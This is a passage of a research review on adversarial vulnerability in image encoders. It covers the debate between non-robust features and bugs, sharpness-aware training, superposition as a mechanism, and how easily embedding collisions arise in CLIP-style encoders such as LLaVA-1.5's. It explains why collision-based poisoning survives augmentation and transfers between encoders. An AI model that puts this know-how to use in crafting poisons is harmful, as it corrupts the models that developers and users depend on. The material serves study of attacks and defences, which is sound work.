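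The comparison was unequal, though. Li and colleagues let the pictures in the robust dataset change without limit, so these came to show the object named by their label. They limited the changes in the non-robust dataset to a Euclidean length of 0.5, or about 2 brightness levels per colour value, so those pictures still showed something else. Training without labels doesn't make an encoder keep a faint pattern unrelated to the rest of the picture. The low scores may therefore be due as much to how faint the patterns were as to what they contained.

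A further experiment by Li and colleagues avoids most of this problem. They started from random noise, so that no visible object competed with the pattern, and took the features from encoders trained without labels. For the contrastive encoder, they altered the noise until its embedding matched that of a photograph, which is again a collision. A new contrastive encoder trained on the resulting images reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a supervised network reached only 18.7%, even though it had the labels. This is better evidence that the patterns depend on the training method. The evidence from masked image modelling is weaker, because its features worked about equally poorly for a new encoder trained by the same method (22.2%) and one trained by contrastive learning (21.7%).

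Attacks also transferred poorly between training methods. Perturbations made on one supervised network fooled supervised networks of other designs, but usually failed on encoders of the same design trained by another method. The attack's objective made a large difference. When Li and colleagues maximised the contrastive training loss, classification accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. When they pushed the embedding as far as possible from its original position, accuracy fell to 33.2%. They concluded that the division between methods is "not absolute". This exception is important for collisions because a collision search also works directly on distances between embeddings.

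Encoders trained without labels are also vulnerable to attack. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, attacked seven of them directly on ImageNet, along with one supervised network. The seven lost between 46% and 57% of their accuracy on average, most of them somewhat less than the supervised network's 55%. They too depend on brittle patterns, though perhaps different ones.

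### A measure for faults of one network

Nakkiran showed in 2019 that an attacker can deliberately build perturbations that fool one network but contain nothing other networks can learn from. He did not establish how often ordinary attacks produce such perturbations by accident. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure this.

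They train four more networks of the same design on the same data, from different random starting weights, and average the class probabilities that the four produce. Call this average f̃. If a perturbation changes a pattern that such networks generally learn, f̃ should change as well. If it exploits a fault in the weights of the attacked network, f̃ should hardly move. The measure for an original image x and its altered version x′ is

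JS_Δ = JS( f̃(x), f̃(x′) ) / ρ

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is 0 when they are identical. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the ensemble's outputs for two unaltered images, one from the class of x and one from the class the attack imitates. If the attack makes the attacked network mistake a cat for a deer, a JS_Δ of 1 means that the attack changes the ensemble's outputs for the cat image as much as its outputs for unaltered cat and deer images differ on average. A value near 0 means that the attack barely changes the ensemble's outputs, which marks it as an adversarial bug.

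The next table shows the percentage of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 with a JS_Δ below 0.10. All the networks were ResNet-50s, and dashes mark combinations with no figure. "Sharpness-aware" refers to a training method described later.

| Largest change | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training | Ordinary training on D_R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – | – |
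| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – | 40.3% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% | 30.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% | 9.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% | – |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% | – |

Against an ordinary network, the weakest attacks relied mostly on bugs, while attacks at 8/255, a common budget for poisons, relied almost entirely on shared features. Exploiting a bug evidently takes a smaller change to the image. Once the budget is large enough to alter a shared feature, the search usually alters one instead of exploiting a bug, perhaps because predictive patterns most influence how the loss varies around an image.

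The high percentages for adversarial training are misleading on their own, because few attacks on the adversarially trained network succeeded. At 5/255, attacks lowered its accuracy by about 9 points, so bugs account for roughly 4 in every 100 test images. On the ordinary network, a change of a single brightness level could exploit bugs in about 18 of every 100 images. Adversarial training therefore seems to remove many bugs as well as making the features more robust.

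Crawford and colleagues checked the measure in two ways. They rebuilt D_det with perturbations designed not to fool the ensemble, and a network trained on it classified 7.8% of test images correctly, compared with 33.4% for the usual version. They also applied the random flips, small crops, slight rotations and colour shifts used in training to adversarial images. Of the ordinary adversarial images, 95.1% kept the attacker's chosen label. Of those designed not to fool the ensemble, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% went back to their original label.

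This second result matters for poisoning because many developers apply such random changes whenever they train an image model. The changes would often destroy a collision that used only bugs before the model learned anything from it, but a collision that used shared features would mostly survive.

The measure has limits, some of which Crawford and colleagues point out. Bugs and features probably lie on a continuum, so any threshold is arbitrary. The method assumes that networks trained from different starting weights end up with similar decision boundaries, which is better established for convolutional networks than for other designs. The experiments used only CIFAR-10 and SVHN, both sets of tiny images.

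### Why the robust dataset gave so little robustness

The table's last column concerns the 2019 result that ordinary training on D_R, the robust dataset, produces a fairly robust network. Ilyas and colleagues measured that robustness with projected gradient descent, which relies on the network's gradients. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, tested it again with AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, not all of which use gradients.

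Tsilivis and colleagues built their own version of D_R and trained four kinds of network on it. With a budget of 8/255, the simplest network classified 52.9% of images correctly under the gradient attack but 0.0% under AutoAttack. None of the four scored above 0.4% under AutoAttack, whereas adversarially trained versions of the same designs scored between 19% and 35%. The networks trained on D_R were extremely confident about nearly every image, and the gradients around correctly classified images had almost vanished, so the gradient attack missed errors that AutoAttack could find.

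Li and colleagues objected that Tsilivis and colleagues had trained without random crops and flips. With these augmentations, a network trained on D_R kept 12.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at the smaller budget of 4/255, compared with 4.3% without them. That is slight robustness, and encoders trained on D_R without labels had almost none. Crawford and colleagues did use random crops and flips, but a 100-step gradient attack at 8/255 still reduced their D_R network to 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training on the original images.

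This undermines the claim that changing the training images can be enough to make a network robust, but not the evidence from D_det about what networks learn from perturbations.

The two groups disagree about the reason. Li and colleagues took the result as a sign that the model adds a weakness of its own to the vulnerability that comes from the data. If that weakness consisted of bugs, most successful attacks on the D_R network should have had a low JS_Δ. At 8/255 only 9.6% had a JS_Δ below 0.10, so most exploited features that similar networks share. Crawford and colleagues also used the D_R network to make a second-generation robust dataset. Its images looked more like those in D_NR, the non-robust set, than those in D_R, so the network had again learned non-robust features, although its training images were supposed to contain none.

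Springer and colleagues' work suggests an explanation. If brittle features respond to pieces of larger patterns, any dataset that shows whole dogs also shows the texture of their noses, and ordinary training can pick out that texture again. I found no test that isolates this explanation from other causes, but it accounts for both the JS_Δ figures and the look of the second-generation pictures.

### Sharpness and faults

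Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains a network so that its loss stays low even when its weights change slightly. It was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary images, but Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that it also gave some robustness. In one comparison, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 3.4% to 25.4% for perturbations of Euclidean length 32/255, and accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly. They attributed the robustness to SAM making a network rely more on robust features, as adversarial training does.

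They supported this with a model much like Tao and colleagues', with one robust value and many weak values of average size η. Adversarial training with budget ε multiplies the relative weight of the robust value by η/(η − ε), which doubles it when ε is half of η. SAM multiplies it by about 1 + 2ε²/3, where ε is now the allowed change in the weights. At ε = 0.1 that is an increase of less than 1%, so SAM's predicted effect is in the right direction but very small.

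Crawford and colleagues had another explanation, that SAM removes bugs. The loss around a bug forms a narrow dip, and SAM discourages sharp changes in the loss. In their tests, SAM cut the share of low-JS_Δ attacks on CIFAR-10 by more than half at budgets up to 5/255, and on SVHN from 34.7% to 0.2% at 3/255. They then measured the size of change needed to fool each network when the search could use only the ensemble's gradients, which forces it to work through shared features. On CIFAR-10, SAM left the features as brittle as ordinary training did, with an average Euclidean length of 0.38 for both, compared with 1.61 for adversarial training.

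This account is more convincing because it rests on direct tests of the features. If it is correct, a victim who trains an encoder with SAM should gain some protection from poisons whose collisions exploit faults of a single encoder, but very little from poisons whose collisions transfer to other encoders.

### Do the findings conflict?

A pattern can be shared by networks with different starting weights and still be useful under only one method of training. The networks in Crawford and colleagues' ensembles had the same design, data and training method as the one under attack, so a pattern could be common to all of them and still be useless to an encoder that learned by filling in missing patches. In that sense, a piece of a meaningful pattern can also be a shortcut. The texture of a dog's nose, for example, may be enough to tell dogs from cats, which is all that supervised training requires,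 but be of little help in reconstructing a hidden leg.

A high JS_Δ doesn't prove that a pattern comes from the data. Networks with the same design could share a weakness caused by that design, as the collisions in untrained networks suggest. The weakness could also come from the way networks store features in overlapping directions, which is the idea behind *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

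The remaining dispute is partly about the word "real". Comparing non-robust features to backdoor markers seems to go too far. A marker predicts a class only because an attacker put it there, whereas networks trained on D_det also recognise unaltered photographs. Li and colleagues' results are better evidence that non-robust features have a limited reach than that they are unreal. Poisoning requires only that the victim's encoder use them.

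Together, the experiments suggest that a collision should work best on the encoder it was made for, then on encoders of the same design, then on other designs trained the same way, and least well on encoders trained by another method. Xu and colleagues and Aghakhani and colleagues observed partial transfer, which agrees with this order. CLIP is hard to place in it because CLIP learns from captions, and Li and colleagues didn't include that method among the four they compared.

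By Crawford and colleagues' measure, attacks at 8/255 hardly use bugs, yet Springer and colleagues' collisions from an ordinary network barely moved the embeddings of some other networks, even at 16/255. The receiving networks' different designs are surely part of the reason, but the attacks also had different goals. Changing a label takes only a few influential features, while a collision has to match an entire embedding, and many of the embedding's numbers may depend on details that no other network computes. If so, collisions contain more that is peculiar to one encoder than label attacks do. Measuring JS_Δ on collisions would be a simple way to test this.

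### Medical images and full-size photographs

Most of this evidence comes from tiny photographs of animals and vehicles. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the D_rand experiment on five sets of medical images, limiting perturbations to 4/255. On PathMNIST, which has nine classes of tissue images, a network trained only on perturbed, relabelled images reached 59.2% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.6% for training on the original images. On chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, it reached 81.6%, compared with 50% for guessing.

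They attribute all of this to non-robust features, but that claim is too strong because they did not run the D_det version, which controls for leaked robust features. Even so, the PathMNIST result is about as far above chance as the CIFAR-10 results were. The images were only 32 pixels wide, so the experiment tests new subject matter but not a new image size.

It also showed that these features fail under ordinary damage to an image, such as blur, noise or compression. On damaged PathMNIST images, accuracy fell from 88.6% to 24.9% for the normally trained network and from 76.1% to 45.8% for an adversarially trained one.

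In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the 50,000 full-size photographs in ImageNet's validation set for images that an adversarially trained network classified correctly and an ordinary network got wrong. These made up 4.3% to 5.0% of the total, depending on the pair of networks in their main comparison. The reverse case, in which only the ordinary network was right, was about twice as common. Zhang and colleagues argue that brittle patterns mislead the ordinary network on the images that only the adversarially trained network got right, even without an attacker. When they filtered out the finest detail, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of these images correctly.

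That figure should be treated with caution because the ordinary network was, by definition, wrong about every image in the group, so any change to the images could only raise its score. Many of the images may have been borderline cases. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group and added a similar number of new ones, which is consistent with this.

In their most useful experiment for understanding collisions, they combined the fine detail of a misleading image with the coarse structure of another photograph. The ordinary network gave the new image the old wrong label only 0.17% of the time. When they recombined an image's own fine and coarse parts, the wrong label returned 99.9% of the time. This fits the view that brittle features respond to parts of a larger pattern and need the rest of it to be present. An optimised perturbation is different because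 the attacker's search can fit it to the image it is added to.

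## 2022 to 2026: interference between overlapping features as the mechanism

The explanations so far concern what an encoder learns from its data or which faults its weights happen to contain. Interpretability researchers have proposed another cause, that networks store more features than they have dimensions. If these features overlap, an attacker can change how strongly one registers by making small changes to many others, including unrelated ones.

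### More features than dimensions

"Feature" has a narrower meaning in this work than in that of Ilyas and colleagues, who allowed any function from an image to a number. Here it means a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in the space of its internal values. The internal values at one layer, h, are then a weighted sum of directions:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M

Each v_i is a direction of length 1, and a_i is how strongly feature i is present. A later layer can measure feature j by projecting h onto v_j, which gives the readout

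v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_i · v_j)

The first term is the feature itself. The sum is interference from every other feature whose direction isn't orthogonal to v_j. A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, so a network that stores more than d features must have some interference.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that networks can store more features than they have dimensions, even though the features then interfere with each other. They call this "superposition". They trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list. With five features and two dimensions, the result depended on how rare the features were. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80%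 of the time, it kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere. A network can also remove small amounts of interference by subtracting a constant from each readout and setting negative results to zero. Both effects limit interference on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can choose combinations of features that those inputs almost never contain.

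### Five features in two dimensions

The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. It represents five features as unit vectors in a plane, spaced 72° apart. The dot product is 0.309 for neighbouring vectors and −0.809 for non-neighbouring ones. Each feature stands for a class. An input's true class is the one with the largest feature, and the classifier picks the class with the largest readout.

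If only feature 1 is active, the input is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the readouts are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. The classifier is right. To make class 2 win, an attacker has to close the gap of 0.691 between the first two readouts. Raising feature i by one unit changes readout 2 minus readout 1 by v_i · (v₂ − v₁):

| Feature | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the gap | −0.691 | +0.691 | +1.118 | 0 | −1.118 |

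The shortest change that closes the gap is proportional to these numbers, so it alters features 3 and 5 more than features 1 and 2. A change of one fifth of each number makes the input (0.862, 0.138, 0.224, 0, −0.224), and the first two readouts tie at 0.655. This change has a Euclidean length of about 0.37, and features 3 and 5 account for 72% of its effect on the gap. With a slightly longer change, the classifier picks class 2, although feature 1 is still by far the largest in the input and the true class is the same.

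If each of the five features had its own dimension, only features 1 and 2 would affect the gap. Closing it would take a perturbation of length 0.71, which would really make feature 2 as large as feature 1, so the classifier would not be making a mistake.

The same example contains a feature collision. Changing each feature by two fifths of its number in the table gives the input (0.724, 0.276, 0.447, 0, −0.447). Feature 1 is still the largest, but the embedding is exactly v₂, the same as for an input with only feature 2. The change has a length of 0.74. Without overlap, reaching v₂ would take a change of length 1.41, and the altered input would be identical to the one it imitates. This attack and the earlier one let feature 5 go negative. If no feature may fall below zero, the lengths rise to about 0.47 for the earlier attack and 0.95 for the collision, still well below the 0.71 and 1.41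 required without overlap.

When M feature directions are spread evenly across d dimensions, overlap reduces the size of the change needed for both attacks by a factor of about √(M/d). With 100 features per dimension, an attacker would need a change about a tenth as large as without overlap. This estimate assumes a single linear layer and an attacker who can set each feature separately, but changing a pixel usually affects many features at once.

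### Changing the overlap and changing the robustness

Elhage and colleagues also attacked their toy networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that as superposition formed, the networks became more than three times as vulnerable to input changes of up to a tenth of the average input's length.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this into a test of cause and effect. They trained 30 toy networks to represent 100 features in 20 dimensions, and varied how often the features were present, from always to 10% of the time. Networks trained on rarer features packed more of them into each dimension, and small attacks damaged their output more. When they used the same kind of attack as Elhage and colleagues, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was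 about 0.99. The one exception to the trend was a dip in vulnerability when the features settled into opposite pairs.

Making features rarer also changes the data, so it doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argued that the change in the data should, if anything, make networks look more robust. They also tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition. It lowered the number of features per dimension at a given rarity, and it halved the average overlap between features in the pair of networks they compared. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would imply, so the arrangement of the feature directions seems to matter as well as their number.

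The evidence from a real image classifier is less direct, because nobody knows its true features well enough to count them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, that had undergone adversarial training of different strengths. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's values as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately a fixed number of directions reproduced its internal values, as expected if it had fewer features in superposition. But an adversarially trained classifier may also ignore fine detail, which might make its internal values simpler to reproduce whether or not the directions overlap less. Shi and colleagues also point out that the measure has untested confounds.

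Gorton and Lewis also counted how many dictionary directions were active at once. In the last group of layers, ordinary images activated 126 on average and images altered by projected gradient descent activated 351. In earlier layers the increase was between 10% and 40%. This fits an attack that slightly changes many features at once, as in the pentagon. A cruder one-step attack raised the count in the last layers by only 2%, so attacks on a network don't always activate many more directions.

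### Predicting the attack from the geometry

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a prediction about individual perturbations. Its toy classifier works much like the pentagon. An input lists evidence for each of k classes, a linear layer W_e compresses it into m numbers, and a second linear layer computes a score for each class by projecting those numbers onto that class's direction w. The true class is the one with the most evidence, so the researchers could recompute it after an attack to check that it hadn't changed.

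Their Proposition 1 gives the change δ of limited Euclidean length that most favours class k over class j:

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

This follows because the change δ moves the difference between the two scores by (w_k − w_j) · W_eδ, which is largest when δ points the same way as W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j). In the pentagon, the formula gives the numbers in the table. Stevinson and colleagues compared it with the perturbations that projected gradient descent found. The cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 with 30 in 10, and 0.92 with 90 in 30. Random directions had a similarity of about 0.

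This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it looks, because the formula holds for any linear classifier, with or without overlap, and any effective search should find roughly the direction it gives. Goodfellow and colleagues made a similar argument in 2014. Shi and colleagues note that the formula alone doesn't establish that superposition causes the vulnerability. Superposition does add an explanation of why the direction involves unrelated classes.

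The controls run by Stevinson and colleagues are better evidence. When they gave the classifier as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When they kept two dimensions and raised the number of classes from two to eight, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% to 11.1%. With five dimensions and the same ratios of classes to dimensions, it fell from 92.0% to 33.5%. They also forced one class's direction to stay at right angles to all the others, and attacks between the other classes then did not change the evidence for that class.

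### Why some attacks transfer

The formula depends only on the angles between directions, so if two networks use the same arrangement but one has it rotated, the same attack works best on both. Stevinson and colleagues state this as Proposition 2.

An attack that works on one arrangement of features can have no effect on another. Suppose a second network also uses a pentagon but places each feature two corners from the previous one instead of next to it. The change that produced a tie in the first network leaves the gap between the two readouts at 1.809 in the second. The changes to features 1 and 2 still favour class 2, but those to features 3 and 5 now favour class 1 by exactly the same amount.

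Training data can lead networks to arrange features in the same way. Stevinson and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different starting weights on three kinds of data. When the features occurred independently, the networks arranged them differently and 5% of attacks transferred. When features tended to occur in fixed pairs, 33% transferred. When each feature tended to occur with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the arrangements became nearly identical and 98% transferred. On this account, attacks can transfer because both networks have learned similar overlaps, even if the perturbation contains nothing typical of the target class.

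Independent researchers repeated the toy experiments in 2026 and reproduced the main results. The perturbations they found matched the formula almost perfectly. As the ratio of classes to dimensions rose from one to four, accuracy under attack fell from 100% to 18.7% with two dimensions and from 97.3% to 30.1% with five. Transfer rose as the arrangements became more alike, though the amounts differed from the original results in two of the three cases.

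They also found that when there was no overlap, attacks matched the formula but failed to change the classifier's answer. This confirms that the match alone is weak evidence of superposition. The geometry also differed in one detail, as features that often occurred together moved towards a shared direction when space was tight instead of staying at right angles.

### Vision transformers with a narrow last layer

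An image classifier's last layer also has one direction per class, which researchers can read directly from its weights. These directions often have to overlap because there are more classes than dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues point out that ResNet-18 computes scores for ImageNet's 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. To control the overlap, they trained vision transformers with a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the class scores.

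For each successful attack, they computed how far the pixel changes push each class's score and how strongly each class's direction overlaps with the direction from the old class to the new one. They left out the old and new classes, which would agree automatically. If interference shapes the attack, the two measurements should be correlated across the remaining classes. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with a maximum change of 2/255.

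| Bottleneck width | Correlation | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation rises as the bottleneck narrows, as predicted. ResNet-50 networks with the same bottlenecks showed the same trend while classifying at least 94% of ordinary images correctly, so it isn't a side effect of poor accuracy. But the high values at narrow widths are partly due to arithmetic. With a width of 2, the network computes all ten scores from two numbers, so a change that raises one score has to move the others in a nearly fixed pattern.

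The last column is a more serious problem for the explanation. With a width of 10, the ten class directions have room to be at right angles, and they nearly are, yet the attack still reduces accuracy from 89.1% to 13.8%. Accuracy on blurred or noisy images rises with the width while the last column stays flat, from which Stevinson and colleagues reasonably infer that the vulnerability is not just a lack of capacity. But removing almost all the overlap between class directions left the networks nearly as easy to fool, so overlap in the last layer can't be the main reason they are vulnerable. The cause could be overlap in earlier layers, which this experiment doesn't measure, or something else.

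They also tested transformers without a bottleneck. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Interference can therefore shape attacks even when a layer has many dimensions available.

The last-layer geometry was similar across networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with "cat" close to "dog", for example, which would help attacks transfer between them. When Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer already trained on millions of ImageNet pictures, accuracy was near 100%, and the order of the classes around the bottleneck differed from run to run. If last-layer geometry is what makes attacks transfer, two such networks should share fewer attacks. This prediction would be worth testing because victims of poisoning usually start from a pretrained encoder.

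Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but they do not conclude that it is necessary. They think attacks exploit whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input, and that superposition may matter most when a network is short of capacity.

Others can now check the vision-transformer results more easily. Second Look Research's *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial vulnerability* is a public set of 80 transformers trained to the same design as the originals. Their accuracies on ordinary images are close to those of the originals, but the release does not include the correlations, so the central claim still needs an independent test. Twenty of the transformers had adversarial training, which raised accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 54.0% to 78.4% at a bottleneck width of 2 but lowered it from 89.9%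 to 85.3% at a width of 10. The usual loss of accuracy from adversarial training evidently depends on the network's capacity.

### What adversarial training removes

If superposition makes networks vulnerable, adversarial training should reduce it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposed that this happens because adversarial training makes a network give up non-robust features, leaving fewer features to pack into the same space. This explanation connects the superposition account to the 2019 account of non-robust features.

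Elimadi used the same toy network as Gorton and Lewis, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, but chose in advance which features would be non-robust. He multiplied the values of thirty features by 6 and those of the other seventy by 0.2. At all four levels of rarity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the seventy weak features. At the two highest levels, an ordinarily trained network dropped none.

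The result is very clean, partly because of how Elimadi set up the experiment. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1, which is about five times the largest value a weak feature could have. An attacker could therefore overwrite any weak feature, so storing it would not have helped a network under constant attack. The network's task was also to reconstruct its input rather than classify it, so no feature predicted a label. "Non-robust" here therefore means only "small", whereas Ilyas and colleagues used it for patterns that are both predictive and fragile. Elimadi acknowledges that the definition is an approximation.

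Elimadi also reports that the dropped features had more interference than the others, but this adds little because the measurement rescales every direction to the same length. Before rescaling, the dropped features had lengths below 0.01, so they could hardly interfere with anything.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce the number of features. They too used sparse autoencoders, but they estimated the number of features directly. If p_i is the share of all activity that belongs to dictionary direction i, their effective number of features is

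F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Four directions with equal shares of the activity give F = 4. If one has 97% of the activity and the other three have 1% each, F is 1.18. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition.

On tasks with two classes, adversarial training raised F to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it lowered F by up to 60%. Wider networks tended to gain features, and narrow ones tended to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues concluded that a network with spare capacity becomes robust by adding features, while a network with too little capacity has to drop some.

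This contradicts the simple prediction that robustness always requires less superposition. It conflicts less with Gorton and Lewis's results, because their ResNet18 had to distinguish 1,000 classes instead of ten and so probably had less room. F also doesn't measure how much directions overlap. It can rise when activity spreads more evenly over the same dictionary, and it depends on the size and settings of the autoencoder, as Bereska and colleagues point out. Since both groups relied on sparse autoencoders, neither result shows clearly what adversarial training does to overlap in a real network.

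### Narrow and wide networks

If narrow layers force features to overlap, and overlap makes a network vulnerable, then a deep, narrow network should be less robust than a shallow, wide one of the same size and accuracy. Huang and colleagues reported the opposite in 2022. A critic of the superposition account considered this the account's most important problem, and added that a network with more features might be vulnerable simply because an attacker has more features to exploit.

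A defender replied that the account does not predict this, because two networks that learn the same features and have the same total number of neurons may have similar amounts of superposition whatever their shape. The critic answered that a thin layer must still hold more information per neuron than a wide one if both carry the same information about an image.

A deep network can discard features and compute new ones from layer to layer, so it may not have to carry every feature in each layer. If it doesn't, a layer's width is a poor measure of how crowded it is. Networks of different shapes also learn different things, so comparing their robustness can't isolate the effect of overlap. The toy experiments vary crowding more directly, but they have only one layer.

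### A mechanism or a replacement

Gorton and Lewis consider it possible that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples. Stevinson and colleagues present it as a complement to explanations based on data. Two earlier examples show that weakness from superposition and weakness from the data can each occur without the other. In the two-value example based on Ilyas and colleagues' Gaussian model, the classifier has two dimensions for two values, so nothing needs to overlap, but it is still brittle. In the pentagon example, the classifier is easy to fool even though each class has a single strong and reliable feature.

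By the 2019 definition, a readout in the pentagon could count as a useful, non-robust feature, because it predicts the class and a small change can reverse it. But it is closer to Goh's mixtures, which combine a reliable signal with sensitivity to something irrelevant. Stevinson and colleagues similarly argue that the same property of an image can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with.

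The experiments with relabelled images are the hardest to explain by superposition alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a new network can learn about real photographs from perturbations because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. The pentagon doesn't reproduce this effect. If we perturb each input towards the next class and label it as that class, as in D_det, the inputs labelled "class 2" look like (0.862, 0.138, 0.224, 0, −0.224). A simple learner that weights each value by its average within a class would associate feature 1 with class 2 and get every ordinary test input wrong. Networks trained on the real D_det recognised many ordinary photographs, so those perturbations must have contained more than interference.

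Superposition is therefore better understood as one way a small change in an image can cause a large change in its embedding than as a replacement for non-robust features. It adds to the 2019 account because it can explain why an attack disturbs unrelated concepts, and why two encoders that have learned the same features may still respond differently to the same attack. It might also help explain the collisions that Sabour and colleagues found in untrained networks, since random directions in a crowded space also overlap. However, an untrained network has no learned features to store.

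Interference also blurs the line between features and bugs. By Crawford and colleagues' measure, it would count as a bug if only one network had that arrangement of directions, and as a shared feature if similar networks had all learned it. A collision that relies on interference should work on another encoder only if that encoder's features overlap in a similar way, even if both encoders recognise check-engine lights equally well.

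## 2021 to 2026: how easily collisions arise in CLIP-style encoders

Most of the evidence so far comes from classifiers. For an encoder, the question is how close an attacker can bring a whole embedding to a specific target embedding.

### How far an embedding can move

In their 2019 replies to the *Distill* comments, Engstrom and colleagues used a ratio that helps to judge this. For an encoder, or any layer of a network, F, and a perturbation budget ε, it is

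R(F) = E_x [ max_δ ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ] / E_{x,z} [ ‖F(x) − F(z)‖₂ ]

The numerator is the largest shift in the embedding that a perturbation δ within the budget can cause, averaged over images x. The denominator is the average distance between the embeddings of two images, x and z. At a ratio of 0.2, the most effective perturbation covers only a fifth of the distance between two typical images, so it can't make them collide.

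For a single pair, let r be the largest shift from F(a) possible within the attacker's budget, divided by the distance between F(a) and F(b). At least 1 − r of that distance always remains. A reduction to 12%, the average Sabour and colleagues achieved, requires r to be at least 0.88. R is an average, so some pairs are easier to collide than it suggests. For example, the features of two dashboard lights are presumably closer together than those of a dashboard light and a horse.

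A high ratio doesn't guarantee a collision, because the shift must also point towards F(b). If the embedding can only move at 60 degrees to that direction, at least 87% of the distance remains however far it moves. To leave only 12%, the shift has to point within 7 degrees of the target. An attacker may therefore have little control over the embedding even when the encoder is very unstable.

Engstrom and colleagues found that the first few layers of two older classifiers, VGG and AlexNet, were almost as robust by this measure as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The later layers of VGG and AlexNet were not, so sensitivity in these networks builds up with depth. They did not measure a CLIP encoder.

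The same researchers also tested collisions with chosen targets in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019). They limited how much a photograph's pixels could change and measured how close its embedding could get to that of another photograph. With ordinary ResNet-50s, they consistently got close to the target while the picture hardly changed. With adversarially trained ones, getting close required a much larger change than any the network had been trained to withstand. With these networks, recognisable parts of the target began to appear in the picture even under a tight limit. The ordinary networks had learned from labels, so collisions do not depend on contrastive training.

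### Which embedding has to match

CLIP produces a pooled vector for the whole image and a separate vector for each patch of it. The large version compares captions with the pooled vector, which has 768 numbers. LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch vectors instead. Its encoder divides a 336 × 336 picture into 576 patches and represents each with 1,024 numbers. That makes 589,824 numbers, more than the picture's 338,688 colour values. Two pictures with the same pooled vector can have quite different patch vectors, so LLaVA-1.5 won't necessarily confuse them.

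Judging by a simple count, collisions in the pooled vector should be easy to produce, because an attacker can adjust 338,688 pixel values and has to match only 768 embedding values. For small changes, where the encoder is roughly linear, at least 337,920 independent directions in pixel space leave the embedding unchanged. Many different changes to the image would then produce the same shift in the embedding, and the attacker can choose the smallest.

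For the patch vectors, by contrast, small pixel changes can reach at most 57% of the independent directions in a space of 589,824 dimensions. If the required shift pointed in a random direction, about 65% of the distance would remain even with no limit on the size of those changes. But the shift isn't random, because the target is itself the embedding of a picture, and patch vectors from real photographs may vary mostly along far fewer directions. Counting dimensions therefore shows that an exact match of all the patch vectors is unlikely, but it doesn't show how close a picture can get.

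The size of the pixel change needed for a collision depends more on how strongly the encoder responds to different changes. Suppose an embedding has two numbers, and a pixel change of length 1 can shift the first by 1 but the second by only 0.01. To shift the embedding by (0.99, 0.14), an attacker needs a change of length 0.99 for the first number and 14 for the second. The first change removes 86% of the distance to the target, and removing the rest takes a change about fourteen times as long. With an encoder like this, an attacker can easily get near a collision, but an exact one is very hard to reach.

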